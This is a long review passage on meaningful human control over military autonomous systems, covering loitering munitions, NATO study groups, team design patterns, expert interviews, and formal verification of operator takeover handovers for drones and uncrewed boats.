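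Suppose a unit wants to send its surveillance drone over a village. If the link is reliable and an operator has time to watch, the unit should use real-time control. If the enemy jams the link, the unit needs prior control, which requires planners who know the village well enough to foresee what the drone will encounter. If the village is also too unpredictable for that, giving the drone a goal instead of instructions makes things worse, because the planners would also have to predict how the drone would pursue it. Under the rule, the unit then has no acceptable pattern for this flight and should get its pictures another way. This could be common in war, since an enemy who jams communications is also likely to act unpredictably.

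### Is the Harpy still under control after two hours?

Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass argue that the Harpy's user is in control even if it attacks two hours after launch, because the user gave detailed instructions and correctly foresaw the setting. By the same reasoning, a planner may have lost control if their drone encounters a funeral the planner did not foresee.

This makes control partly a matter of luck. Suppose two equally prepared crews launch Harpys over similar areas. Nothing changes in the first area, but in the second an ambulance stops next to the radar after an hour. Only the first crew clearly had meaningful control, because only it foresaw the situation correctly, although both crews knew and did the same things at launch. A commander therefore can't verify this kind of control before the mission, only estimate how likely the forecast is to hold.

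Critics doubt that control before launch is enough. SIPRI (2020), a peace research institute in Stockholm, shares the concern of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that autonomy creates more distance in time, space and understanding between a decision to use force and its consequences. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, writing on the ICRC's blog in 2023, find significant uncertainty about when and where loitering munitions use force, and about how precisely operators can control the choice of targets. The philosopher Linda Eggert, whom Schraagen quotes, argues that programming a weapon to attack enemy combatants doesn't put it under human control later, when it selects individual people. It may not be clear why the weapon selected one person rather than another.

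Schraagen, who also works at TNO, replies that a weapon's autonomy always has bounds. People decide what the weapon should do and set its limits, and it selects and attacks targets only within them. If it behaves in unintended ways, testing should have revealed this and commanders should refuse to use it. He sees no reason to want control over a Harpy after launch unless one distrusts its targeting criteria or the tests.

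This addresses concerns about the weapon better than concerns about its surroundings. Tests can show that a Harpy recognizes the right radar, but not what will be beside that radar two hours later. A radar on a truck moving at 40 kilometers an hour could be 80 kilometers away by then, in the middle of a town. Schraagen accepts that a Harpy may cause collateral damage and points out that human drone operators make mistakes too. They do, but an operator who sees an ambulance beside the target can still call off the attack, which the Harpy's user cannot do.

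In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) defends control before launch in more practical detail. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to distinguish a tank from a car, but perhaps not from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, launch it at night when farmers are at home, make it shut down after an hour, and require several sensors to agree before it attacks. Each limit rules out some possible failures, and engineers can check most of the limits.

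Wood also answers the problem of luck differently. For Wood, a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing controls the grenade, even though civilians may be inside. People never fully control outcomes, and those who use a weapon carelessly still control it, but badly. On this view, both Harpy crews had control. However, establishing that someone had control then does less to settle whether an attack was acceptable, and Wood leaves much of that question to other ethical and legal principles. He also assumes that users act in good faith and know their weapon's limitations, and that the weapon doesn't keep learning in the field.

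Requiring a human at the moment of attack has drawbacks too. Wood notes that this requirement would rule out missile defenses that often have to work without human input. According to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, the researcher Heather Roff worries that the requirement makes older and more harmful weapons seem preferable simply because a person pushes the button.

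The case for the Harpy is therefore good where little can change, such as around an isolated radar on an uninhabited coast, and poor where people and vehicles move around. The number of hours matters less than what can happen in them, so two hours over empty sea may be easier to foresee than ten minutes over a market. It would help to measure how well users foresee these changes, but van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass describe anticipatory awareness and system understanding as far less well known than situation awareness. They suggest that simulating possible courses of action could help people foresee what a machine will encounter.

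### Whether a machine can be a teammate

The teaming pattern is meant to avoid the weaknesses of the others. Van Diggelen and colleagues had argued that a supervisor makes a poor failsafe, and that a machine designed as a teammate could manage the collaboration more actively. Like a good human colleague, it would work alone for a while, notice when something had changed and alert people in time. People could then look after several machines without watching each one or foreseeing everything.

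One objection is that a machine can't be a teammate. Wood argues that machines are not agents and that they execute processes rather than make decisions. He thinks they should extend a person's will, and he contrasts such "will-extending" systems with "will-offloading" ones, which lead people to hand over their judgment. His main example of a will-offloading system is software that recommends targets. Its users may defer to it until they are only pressing buttons, even though a human formally makes every choice. By this standard, a Harpy with careful limits can leave a person more in control than software that recommends targets.

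Designers can reply that they use "agent" in a weaker sense than Wood does, and that their diagrams don't depend on the philosophical question. In the 2023 chapter, the human is the only moral agent on the team. The concern about deference is harder to dismiss because it applies whatever the machine is called. Many of the health professionals in the triage experiment deferred to plain advice, and people might defer even more to a machine that behaves like a trusted colleague.

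In 2016, Elish raised the related problem that shared control makes it harder in practice to determine who is accountable, even though the usual talk of robots working alongside people suggests smooth cooperation. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass acknowledge that their own pattern has this problem. The more varied the parties in control, the harder it is to name someone as responsible, and indirect control gives people more opportunity to evade responsibility.

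The patterns are meant to guard against blind trust by requiring that trust be justified. The studies of trust repair that Schraagen reviews show why this requirement matters. In one military setting, a single unethical act immediately worsened people's view of an autonomous teammate, and neither apologies nor denials were enough to rebuild their trust. In another study, an apology worked best when it both expressed regret and explained what had happened. If an apology restores trust while the fault remains, people trust the machine more than they should. Designers would need to measure both whether people trust the machine and whether that trust matches its reliability.

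The pattern also keeps some of the burden it was meant to remove, because the human has to remain "at the ready." This is close to the failsafe role that van Diggelen and colleagues criticized, except that a good teammate would call early enough for the human to catch up. To do this for moral questions, the machine must be able to recognize them, as in pattern 10 of the 2023 chapter.

The house search doesn't show whether the robots need to be teammates. They scout, detect something and report it, and the soldiers decide what to do. In the terms of Schulte and his co-authors, this could simply be delegation to capable tools. A harder test would require a robot to recognize that the soldiers had misunderstood its report, or to stop its own search because they needed help.

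Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass wrote in 2024 that even the most sophisticated AI systems showed only elementary forms of team behavior, and that large language models had brought some progress but not enough for human-level teamwork. They concluded that meaningful human control based on teaming was "not yet feasible". That conclusion is open to question again now that AI agents are more capable.

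## 2019–2025: What NATO's studies of human control made of the patterns

Van Diggelen worked on the military patterns while also leading several NATO groups on meaningful human control. These groups had to work out what human control consists of, so that designers would know what a pattern should achieve, whereas the members of HFM-247 had tried out patterns on their own projects.

### Six dimensions of control

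The exploratory team HFM-ET-178, which van Diggelen co-chaired, came first. In *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control*, van Diggelen (2019) used a naval scenario to explain the problem. Small boats are moving toward a warship. Some are probably fishing boats, but one fast contact is probably an attack craft and another probably a drone. The crew has too much information and little time, and the enemy may be trying to mislead them.

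Van Diggelen contrasted two responses to situations like this. Some people argue that armed forces need autonomous AI because battles are becoming too fast for human involvement, and that artificial ethics could even make war more humane. Others want people to control each attack and would prohibit all lethal autonomous weapons. Neither side specifies what the person on the warship should be able to see or do.

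The exploratory team answered with six dimensions of control. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, describe them as matters of degree, so a person can have more or less of each. Applied to the surveillance drone, they might reveal these faults:

| Dimension | Control over the drone is weak if |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The operator can only accept or cancel the one route on offer |
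| Ability to influence the system | No command can stop a descent once it has begun |
| Time | The drone reaches the village before the operator has read the alert |
| Understanding of the situation | The operator sees an icon instead of the people on the ground |
| Understanding of the system | The operator doesn't know that the drone is relying on a blurred image |
| Prediction | The operator can't tell what the drone will do if the link fails |

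A pattern specifies who acts and when, but two units with identical pattern diagrams could still perform very differently on the six dimensions.

NATO researchers continued with a workshop, HFM-322, whose June 2023 report proposed certifying human-machine teams. HFM-330, a research task group, carried out the longest study, which took four years.

### HFM-330 and control over a system's whole life

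HFM-330 had at least 15 members, from the United States, the Netherlands, Britain, Germany, Sweden, Australia and France. The group knew the method well because its members included Miller, Shively, Schulte and Donath, who had all written about patterns in 2016, as well as van Diggelen.

Its final report, the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025. NATO released it on January 14, 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.

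The first chapter classifies control by the same three questions as the military patterns of 2024, but with only two options for each: real-time or prior, single or distributed, and direct or indirect. So a NATO report did include the ideas behind the patterns, whether or not it also included the diagrams.

HFM-330 concluded that meaningful human control is not a feature that engineers can add to a machine. It depends on a whole system of people, technology and organizations, and it needs attention throughout the life of that system. The group divided this life into stages, which Boardman and McNeish describe. For the surveillance drone, they might go like this:

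1. **Law, policy and doctrine.** The armed forces decide what they will allow drones to do near civilians.
2. **Design and development.** Engineers divide the work between drone and operator and build the screen on which the operator sees the village.
3. **Testing.** Evaluators check whether operators can really intervene, across all the places where the unit intends to fly.
4. **Training and mission planning.** Operators learn the drone's limitations, and planners set boundaries for this flight.
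5. **Mission execution.** The operator watches and intervenes, or the drone keeps to the limits it received.
6. **Debrief.** The unit reports any loss of control, and engineers and commanders change the drone or the procedures.

The stages form a cycle, and a change of setting can send the unit back to an earlier stage. If a unit moves from farmland to a city, someone may have to redesign and retest parts of the arrangement in the field. A team design pattern belongs mostly to the second stage, though planners could also use one to choose between real-time and prior control for a particular flight. A well-chosen pattern still fails if nobody trains the operator or if commanders add three more drones to the operator's workload.

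This view explains why control can disappear without anyone changing the design. It also makes responsibility harder to assign, since a legislator, an engineer, a trainer and an operator have all contributed to the result. If the drone films a funeral, each can blame another stage. Boardman and McNeish therefore ask for clear lines of accountability and for records of who is responsible for an AI system's effects. A pattern could help with the part that concerns the mission, because it specifies who decides what.

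### The 17 methods

HFM-330 identified 17 methods for keeping people in control. According to Nordic Defence Sector, they include design guidelines, measures of situation awareness and training for organizations. The group stressed that no single solution works everywhere and that different stakeholders should be involved from the early stages of design.

Team design patterns would fit easily among design guidelines, but neither GovConExec nor Nordic Defence Sector mentions them or lists the individual methods. Both describe the 17 methods as "potential", and the group hopes they will be a basis for further research. That modest claim suits patterns well, since researchers had tested so few of them with people working alongside real machines.

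HFM-330 used what it calls a holistic bow-tie model to show how the methods relate to each other. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), several of them members of the group, had set out the model in the book chapter *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*. It connects a human and a machine with the organization and society around them, and even with larger systems such as the Earth and space. The model gives a commander a reason to look beyond the operator's screen, but it is less useful to an engineer, because knowing that an organization affects control doesn't help anyone decide how long a handover should take.

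### A British way to divide the work

Boardman and McNeish presented their paper at HFM-377, a NATO symposium held in Amsterdam in 2024. Both work at Dstl, the British defense ministry's science laboratory, and Boardman was a member of HFM-330. They prefer the term "context-appropriate human involvement", which British policy also uses, because the involvement needed depends on the setting and on what the system can do. For example, an operator might reasonably leave a drone unsupervised over empty fields but not over a market.

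The NATO studies leave the division of work between people and machines to each project rather than proposing a standard one. The project analyzes its tasks, allocates them, and regularly reviews the allocation as the design changes and users try it out. Designers treat a loss of human involvement as a risk, much as they would treat a mechanical failure. A catalogue of patterns instead starts with ready-made allocations, from which designers choose one that suits the task. A project could use both by taking a pattern as its first proposal and changing it if the task analysis or a test shows a fault.

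Boardman and McNeish also broaden what counts as human control. A commander can control a drone's effects by deciding whether, where and for how long to use it. They adopt a framework that sorts such measures by layer (governance, social or technical) and by whether they apply before, during or after deployment. Dividing functions between human and machine is one of its more than thirty examples, along with legal reviews, rules of engagement, checks on training data and incident investigations.

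The most practical part of the paper is a set of example requirements that HFM-330 drafted for the six dimensions. One requires a system to give trained people enough time to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide whether to intervene, and act on that decision. Another, for periods without supervision, requires the system to give people the information they need to understand the situation it is likely to meet. This understanding is close to the anticipatory awareness that prior control depends on.

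The draft requirements use placeholders in square brackets, such as "sufficient time". Each project has to replace these with something measurable and add an acceptance test, often with users in a live or simulated environment. Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as something unambiguous that engineers can test or measure, so the drafts don't yet meet their definition.

A pattern can show which interval to measure, but the length of that interval still has to come from experiments. In the takeover pattern, the interval runs from the moment civilians appear on the screen until the operator has control of the altitude. In the pattern with a rule set before takeoff, the operator may need hours, but nearly all of them come before the flight.

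Boardman and McNeish warn that people may control each system in a group and still lose control of the group as a whole, a problem that remains difficult for both approaches. Suppose one drone moves away from a village to protect people's privacy, and a second treats this as a gap in coverage and flies in. Each operator's pattern may be working as intended, so somebody has to draw and test the two teams together to find the fault.

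HFM-377 as a whole drew 180 participants from 28 countries and was about information warfare, a broader subject than drones and weapons. The executive summary, the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, contrasts the fear of "killer robots" with the speed and complexity of modern warfare, which it presents as the real difficulties. It recommends more research on how people and AI interact, robust measures of human control, and collaboration among users, engineers and scientists from the start.

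### Twelve experts compare eight machines

That kind of cooperation is one of the main reasons for drawing patterns, but it requires people from different professions to understand a drawing in the same way. In 2025, van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince reported in *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* how differently experts think about control. Between March and May 2024 they had interviewed four specialists in human factors, four in engineering and AI, three philosophers and one military expert, all from Australia or the Netherlands. They interviewed no lawyers, although lawyers are among the people who need to understand the patterns.

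The interviewers used the repertory grid technique, which the psychologist George Kelly introduced in 1955 to find out how individuals see the world. The interviewer presents three things and asks which two are alike and how they differ from the third. In the practice round, someone might pair a cat and a dog because they make suitable pets and an elephant does not. "Suitability as a pet" becomes one of that person's constructs, a scale with two opposite ends. The person then rates everything in the set on that scale from 1 to 5.

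For the interviews themselves, the researchers chose eight cases:

- a car with a human driver
- a Reaper drone with its remote crew
- an anti-radar loitering munition like the Harpy
- the face-recognizing assassination drone from *Slaughterbots*
- a general-purpose robot that takes written orders through a large language model
- a robotic teammate, based on the one in the film *Terminator*
- a computer virus like Stuxnet, which attacks only one kind of target
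- an agent that spreads personalized propaganda on social media

The interviewers asked the experts to compare the cases "from a perspective of control in a socio-technical system". One expert proposed comparing them by the moment of control, which runs from continuous to prior, and rated the car and the Reaper 1 and both self-guided attack drones 5.

The experts produced 156 constructs. Many had similar meanings, so the researchers grouped them by hand. One researcher proposed the groups and another refined them until the two agreed. This gave 17 common constructs, which covered 111 of the originals. Another 26 came from one expert each, and the researchers set the remaining 19 aside as unclear. No construct came from all twelve experts. Autonomy came up most often, followed by destructiveness, the timing of control, and whether a system has a physical body.

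Van Diggelen and colleagues measured agreement between each pair of experts by dividing the number of constructs both had used by the number that either had used. A pair would score 1 if they had used the same set and 0 if they had none in common. The average was 0.1755. Two experts who each named ten constructs and shared three would score 3/17, or about 0.18.

The average overlap is low, but that doesn't prove the experts misunderstand each other. They listed whatever came to mind, and someone who didn't mention training may still agree that it matters. The researchers knew of no other repertory grid study that had used this measure, so they couldn't tell whether the overlap was unusually small. The average also covers all pairs of experts, so it doesn't show whether a philosopher and an engineer differ more than two engineers do.

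### Which parts of a pattern people may read alike

The ratings are more informative about patterns, because they show whether experts who used the same idea applied it in the same way. For each common construct, van Diggelen and colleagues calculated how widely the ratings of each case varied, using the standard deviation, and averaged this over the eight cases. Several constructs correspond to things that a pattern has to convey:

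| Construct | Times mentioned | Average variation | What it corresponds to in the patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of control | 12 | 0.7 | Real-time or prior control |
| Human involvement | 6 | 0.8 | A human in or out of the loop |
| Command abstraction | 6 | 1.0 | Precise instructions or open ones |
| Situation awareness | 6 | 1.1 | What the human has to know |
| Autonomy | 16 | 1.3 | How much the machine does alone |
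| Moral sensitivity | 4 | 1.4 | Which work counts as moral |
| Trust | 7 | 1.4 | The condition for teaming |
| Team membership | 3 | 2.1 | Whether the machine is a teammate |

The experts classified control by its timing fairly consistently, which helps the patterns because they depend heavily on the difference between prior and real-time control. The experts disagreed more about moral sensitivity, and this affects the notation that marks moral work in red. An engineer might mark "choose an altitude" as ordinary work while a philosopher marks it red, and the two would then assign it to different team members.

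Ratings of team membership varied most, with a spread close to the maximum possible for three ratings on a five-point scale (about 2.3). Three ratings are too few to support much, but the result fits the dispute over whether a machine can be a teammate. A designer who labels a pattern "human-machine teaming" should probably also say what the machine will do, such as call for help or stop when a soldier has misunderstood it.

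The experts agreed more on which machines were similar than on how to describe the similarity. Their ratings put the language-model robot close to the teammate, and the loitering munition close to the assassination drone. The virus and the propaganda agent were also close, but less so. This suggests that people from different fields can agree more easily on concrete cases than on abstract terms, which is a good reason to include an example in every pattern's table.

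Van Diggelen and colleagues also asked the experts to rate how morally acceptable each case was. On average, they rated the propaganda agent worst, with the assassination drone close behind, but opinions varied widely. Some saw no fundamental difference between the assassination drone and the anti-radar munition. Others objected to the drone because they thought its face recognition was unreliable. Some thought working with a robotic teammate kept people closely involved in decisions, while others worried that loose instructions could hide an immoral order.

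Many of the experts wanted more context before they judged, such as how the algorithm had been tested and under what conditions it would be used. A pattern leaves out these details so that designers can reuse it. Two people can therefore read a diagram the same way and still disagree about whether the arrangement is acceptable, because each has imagined a different village, enemy or test record.

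The researchers used the common constructs to build a map of how one design choice affects others. A covert mission, for instance, calls for few radio signals, which pushes designers toward more autonomy, and that leaves the operator less aware of the situation. The map could help a team see why it needs a certain pattern before drawing it. The study didn't test whether experts understand each other better when they use the map. A more direct test of the patterns would be to give the same diagram to a commander, an engineer and a lawyer and ask each to describe what happens when the operator fails to answer a call.

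### Research advice and official rules

NATO's research groups give advice, which armed forces are free to ignore. Boardman and McNeish state that their paper does not represent the British defense ministry's views or its current or future policy. NATO prints a similar notice in its chief scientist's report on cognitive warfare. In 2023, van Diggelen accurately described the work on military patterns as a first step toward standards.

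Official policy requires human involvement, but in general terms. Since 2022, British policy has opposed systems without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". A 2023 American directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". HFM-330's report relates its idea of control to NATO's Principles of Responsible AI. A project could use team design patterns to show how it meets any of these standards, but neither the British nor the American wording prescribes them or any other way of describing who does what.

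It is difficult to make a more specific rule because states have not agreed on what human control of autonomous weapons means. Some worry that the phrase is too ambiguous for law. Boardman and McNeish thought in 2024 that specific methods and good practice still needed significant work. TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* describes two research products, a prototype for delegating tasks to robots and a laboratory test that measures the degree of human control.

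An acquisition rule based on patterns would have to go further, perhaps by requiring a manufacturer to name the pattern for each function of a drone, list what the pattern demands of the operator, and provide test results for each demand. *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026), an article based on a workshop at NATO's command-and-control center, describes cultural adaptation, knowledge of the systems, trust and training as essential for teaming. A manufacturer can supply little of this with the drone, so a headquarters would also have to prepare its staff for teaming.

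## From diagrams to requirements that can be checked, 2018–2026

A manufacturer can show that a drone follows a pattern only if the pattern rules some behavior out. For someone to check a system against it, a pattern has to specify:

- the states the team can be in, such as the drone surveying or the operator flying
- the conditions under which the team moves from one state to another
- who has authority over each decision in each state
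- how long each change may take
- what happens if nobody responds

The takeover pattern of 2023 covers the states, the conditions and the authority. The machine works while the human watches, and the human takes over when they notice a moral question. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that designers should specify how the transfer works, including whether the human is available and aware of the situation. But the pattern sets no time limit and does not specify what the drone should do if the operator has left the console. Two engineers could both follow the pattern and build drones that behave differently in that case, with one continuing to descend and the other stopping.

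### A vocabulary and a grammar

Some researchers began by defining terms more exactly. In 2018, Neerincx and colleagues linked patterns to ontologies, which software can use to check an entry for gaps and contradictions. If the ontology defines a handover as having a giver, a receiver and a task, a program can reject an entry with no receiver, but it can't check whether the receiver will be ready in six seconds.

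A small experiment showed what such a vocabulary needs. For *Ontology-Based Reflective Communication for Shared Human-AI Recognition of Emergent Collaboration Patterns* (2023), van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues had ten students watch 14 short videos of a person and a robot freeing an earthquake victim from a pile of rocks. In one pattern, the person clears the small rocks and then waits while the robot clears the large ones. The students described what they saw by dragging blocks into two boxes on a screen, one for the situation and one for the team's actions.

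The students' descriptions made sense overall and at least partly matched the researchers' own. However, the students often recorded that the robot was waiting and left out any waiting by the human. Most sometimes described the human and the robot separately, without connecting their actions. They also wanted to show that one action triggered another, which the blocks didn't allow. The researchers concluded that the ontology needed parallel actions, along with conditions that must hold before and after a task.

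During a handover, the drone has to keep flying while the operator looks at the screen, and it must not release the controls until the operator confirms. An engineer can't write that rule down without a way to express parallel actions and conditions.

In *A Design Pattern Language for Hybrid Intelligent Teams*, Tajaddini, Brinkman and colleagues (2021) pointed out that most pattern languages are only catalogues. They planned to add a grammar, a formal set of rules for combining patterns, and software tools such as an editor and a validator. A grammar could, for example, require a handover between any frame where the human works and any frame where the machine works. The validator would then reject a drawing of phased autonomy with an arrow straight from manual to autonomous work.

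A diagram can follow the grammar and still describe a bad team. Tajaddini and colleagues therefore wanted to build patterns into concrete systems and see how far those systems behaved as the patterns described. They also wanted to find out how reliably engineers could turn a pattern into a solution. This work was still only a three-page plan, and the next step was to review the existing literature.

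Van Zoelen and colleagues made more modest progress with the use cases they explored at a workshop in 2022. Groups of about six people mapped out each case, and the researchers derived three patterns from the maps. In the first, the AI advises and a human acts. In the second, the AI acts and a human checks its information. In the third, the AI acts but calls a human when it needs help.

Each entry numbers its steps. In the entry where the AI calls for help, for instance, the AI performs its task, notices that it needs a human, and sends a request with the relevant information. The human then decides and hands the task back. An evaluator could check a system's log to see whether these events happened in order. The entries also list expected effects, such as a lower mental workload, which an experiment could test.

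The steps have no time limits and assume that someone answers. In the firefighting case, a ground robot finds a victim in a burning factory and notifies a firefighter if it can't handle the situation. If the firefighter is busy carrying someone else out, the pattern doesn't specify what the robot should do next. Van Zoelen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overlooked practical constraints because few domain experts took part, and that nobody had evaluated the patterns in working systems.

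### Diagrams that match the running software

Engineers can check much more when the diagram and the software come from the same model. Evertsz and Thangarajah (2020) developed a method for this in *A Framework for Engineering Human/Agent Teaming Systems*, as part of a long-running program of simulations for air-combat training. These simulations need many support staff to play wingmen and enemies, and the researchers wanted mixed teams of people and agents to fill these roles instead.

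Their diagrams show the team's goals, who is responsible for each goal, and how the team is organized. Another diagram, the coordination plan, specifies which actions happen in sequence and which happen at the same time. The agents run on the same model, and the human sees the current plan on screen with the actual names and positions filled in.

They tested this in the strategy game StarCraft. A messenger crosses a map surrounded by four marines, and a human controls the one on the west flank. When enemies attack from the east, the northern marine is supposed to fight them while the human moves into the gap at the northwest. Once both have finished, the team returns to formation. Because each step in the plan has an assigned actor and a place in the order, an evaluator can identify exactly where someone departed from it.

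Sixteen people with a background in computer science took part, and eight of them saw the diagrams. The table shows how many in each group acted correctly at each checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | With diagrams | Without diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Keep formation | 8 | 7 |
| Stay out of the fight in the east | 7 | 2 |
| Move northwest to fill the gap | 7 | 0 |
| Fight the attacker from the north | 7 | 0 |
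| Return to formation | 6 | 6 |
| Fight the western attacker while moving east | 6 | 0 |
| Fight the attacker from the southeast | 6 | 0 |

The difference is large, but the groups had different information. All participants knew that the human was responsible for the west flank, but only those shown the diagrams had the instruction to move northwest. The study therefore shows that people coordinate better when the system gives them their next step, and a line of text might have done this as well as a diagram.

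Most people without diagrams made the mistake of running east. They remembered their orders but thought the surprise attack had made the original strategy useless. A model in which the human always follows the plan would leave out this behavior. Evertsz and Thangarajah warn that people with only a few seconds to act probably won't have time to look at a diagram.

### The takeover pattern as a specification

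The following illustration, with invented numbers, turns "the human takes over when civilians appear" into something an engineer can check. It needs three states:

| State | Who controls the altitude | The state ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Surveying | The drone, which flies low | The operator sees civilians and asks for control |
| Handover | The drone, which may only keep its present course and altitude | The operator confirms having control |
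| Human control | The operator | The drone is clear of civilians and the operator hands control back |

The design also has to meet two requirements:

1. **The drone never makes the moral decision.** It flies low over civilians only if a person has chosen that.
2. **The human has enough time.** Detection time + handover time + decision time ≤ time available.

Suppose civilians appear on the screen 10 seconds before the drone reaches them. The operator needs 2 seconds to notice them, 6 to take over and 5 to decide, for a total of 13 seconds, so the design fails the time requirement. It also fails the requirement about moral decisions, because the drone flies low over the civilians for 3 seconds before anyone has decided whether it should.

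The engineer could give the operator only 2 seconds to decide, but the decision would be poorly informed. Flying about a quarter slower would also work, since the drone would take 13 seconds to reach the civilians. A more robust solution is to add a safe holding action. When the operator asks for control, the drone turns away, switches off its camera and circles over empty fields.

If turning away takes 3 seconds, the drone is out of the way 5 seconds after the civilians appear, within the 10 seconds available. The operator still decides at second 13, when the drone has been circling for 8 seconds. If it can circle for two minutes, the design meets both requirements. The engineer also has to specify what the drone does after two minutes without an answer, which might be to fly home along a route that planners have approved.

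The holding action is a form of prior control because people chose it before the flight. They have to make sure that it is acceptable wherever the drone might use it. Circling over a market, for example, would not be acceptable. Some machines, such as a ship's defenses against an incoming missile, have no safe way to wait.

The design also depends on the operator noticing the civilians. An operator who looks away for 10 seconds doesn't ask for control, so the drone doesn't turn. The drone could detect civilians and start circling on its own, but then engineers would have to test its detector, which is probably a learned component.

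### What a model checker can prove

A model checker is a program that searches every state a model can reach for a sequence of events that breaks a requirement. For the drone, it could prove that the model never allows low flight over people the operator has marked unless the operator has chosen to fly low. It could also prove that the drone and the operator never have control at the same time, and that every unanswered request ends with the drone flying home.

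Model checkers are especially good at finding unlucky coincidences. Suppose the operator confirms control just as the two minutes run out. The drone might start for home while the operator believes they are flying it. Testers could run hundreds of flights without seeing this.

The checker takes the 2, 6 and 5 seconds as given. Only trials with people can show whether operators notice civilians within 2 seconds, understand what they see and decide well under pressure. Averages from such trials aren't enough, because the slow cases matter most. If operators stay within the limit for each of the three steps 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, about one takeover in seven would exceed at least one limit (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%).

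Engineers also need to write requirements in a form a checker can use. FRET, a tool from NASA, lets them write in restricted English and translates the result into logic. A requirement for the drone might read, "Upon takeover_request the drone shall within 3 seconds satisfy circling." *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) uses the tool for a robot that helps people get dressed and derives the formal requirements from a hazard analysis. According to its review of earlier work, researchers had already written FRET patterns for mobile robot missions, but these didn't explicitly include the human team member. Team design patterns could help fill that gap because they already specify what the human does.

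A checker can only test requirements that someone has thought of, which is why the hazard analysis comes first. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes a method called STPA, which looks for accidents that can happen even when every component works correctly. The 13-second takeover is an example, since the camera, the radio link and the operator all do their jobs. An analyst using STPA first decides what belongs to the system, including the people, and then asks how each command could be unsafe. For the operator's takeover, the answers might be:

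| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The operator doesn't notice the civilians |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | The operator takes over while the drone is avoiding a power line |
| It comes at the wrong time | The operator takes over after the drone has passed the civilians |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | The operator hands back control while people are still below |

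An engineer can derive a requirement from each answer. In the power line case, for example, the drone must finish avoiding an obstacle before it releases the controls, and the engineer must add the resulting delay to the handover time.

An analyst can also treat the human's failure to respond as a fault. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) does this for a pilot working with a partly autonomous system. The researchers gave each part of the model a contract stating what that part guarantees if certain assumptions hold, so they could verify the whole system from the contracts without analyzing every detail at once. They first assumed that the pilot always responds to an alert about an unreliable sensor, then dropped this assumption to see how the system behaved. Engineers could check any pattern that includes a handover in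 the same way, both with and without a response from the operator.

A rule can be exact enough to check and still be bad for moral decisions. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) presents a mathematical rule for passing control between a human and a machine. The machine keeps control as long as the difference between the expected future costs of machine and human control is below a threshold H/p, where p describes how inclined the human is to override the machine.

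The original rule uses matrices, but it can be illustrated with single numbers. If H is 6, an alert operator with p = 0.9 gives a threshold of about 6.7, while a tired one with p = 0.3 gives a threshold of 20. The machine therefore keeps control much longer when the operator is tired. The paper presents this as a realistic account of how people behave, and it may be useful for routine steering. In the case of the drone over the village, the machine would make more moral decisions as the operator got more tired. The rule protects the human better when control passes from the human to the machine, because an operator who has control gives it up only by mutual agreement.

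Some researchers combine proofs with trials. *Plenty to FRET About* cites a project that used model checking, simulation and experiments to verify a handover task in manufacturing. Another project modeled both people and service robots and used statistical model checking, which estimates how likely a mission is to succeed. That approach suits takeovers because engineers can enter the whole range of handover times from a trial instead of a single number. A third technique, runtime verification, checks a system while it operates. A monitor on the surveillance drone could time every handover and have the drone turn away if the operator takes too long. *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) applies formal verification to human-autonomy teams guided by a language model.

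### A pattern for naval drone boats

In 2026, van Tuijn and colleagues tried to make patterns more precise by combining them with levels of automation. Their example is a fleet of uncrewed boats on naval surveillance. They started from an eight-level scale that Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003), in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, had developed for spacecraft with human crews. They gave each level a name and a position relative to the control loop:

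| Level | Name | Human's position | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Mission delegation | Out of the loop | The human sets a mission, then gets no updates and can't intervene |
| 7 | Mission delegation with veto | On the loop | The machine informs the human only if necessary, and the human can override it only after it has started to act |
| 6 | Goal delegation | On the loop | The human sets goals; the machine acts and informs the human, who can then intervene |
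| 5 | Play delegation | On the loop | The machine picks a prepared plan, and the human has some time to veto it |
| 4 | Task delegation | In the loop | The human chooses among proposed tasks, but the machine goes ahead with its own proposal if the human takes too long |
| 3 | Informed | In the loop | The human assigns tasks and closely supervises the machine |
| 2 | Operated | In the loop | The human does the work with the machine's help |
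| 1 | Human | Is the loop | The human does everything |

For each level, a diagram shows who contributes to the four steps of the OODA loop, a military model of decision-making: observe, orient (interpret what one sees), decide and act. A designer can therefore choose a different level for each step.

The researchers began with one pattern that used level 4 throughout and one that used level 6. They built an interface for each, and two experts in naval operations tried them in a scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither level was clearly better in every situation, so the researchers designed a mixed pattern:

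- **Observe.** The boats gather and filter information by themselves, and the operator can ask for details.
- **Orient.** The boats suggest what each contact is and explain why. The operator can look at the unfiltered data to check.
- **Decide.** The boats rank possible actions and give their reasons, but the operator can create a different action.
- **Act.** The boats carry out routine maneuvers automatically, such as keeping out of each other's way. Actions that are critical for safety or could escalate a conflict need the operator's approval.

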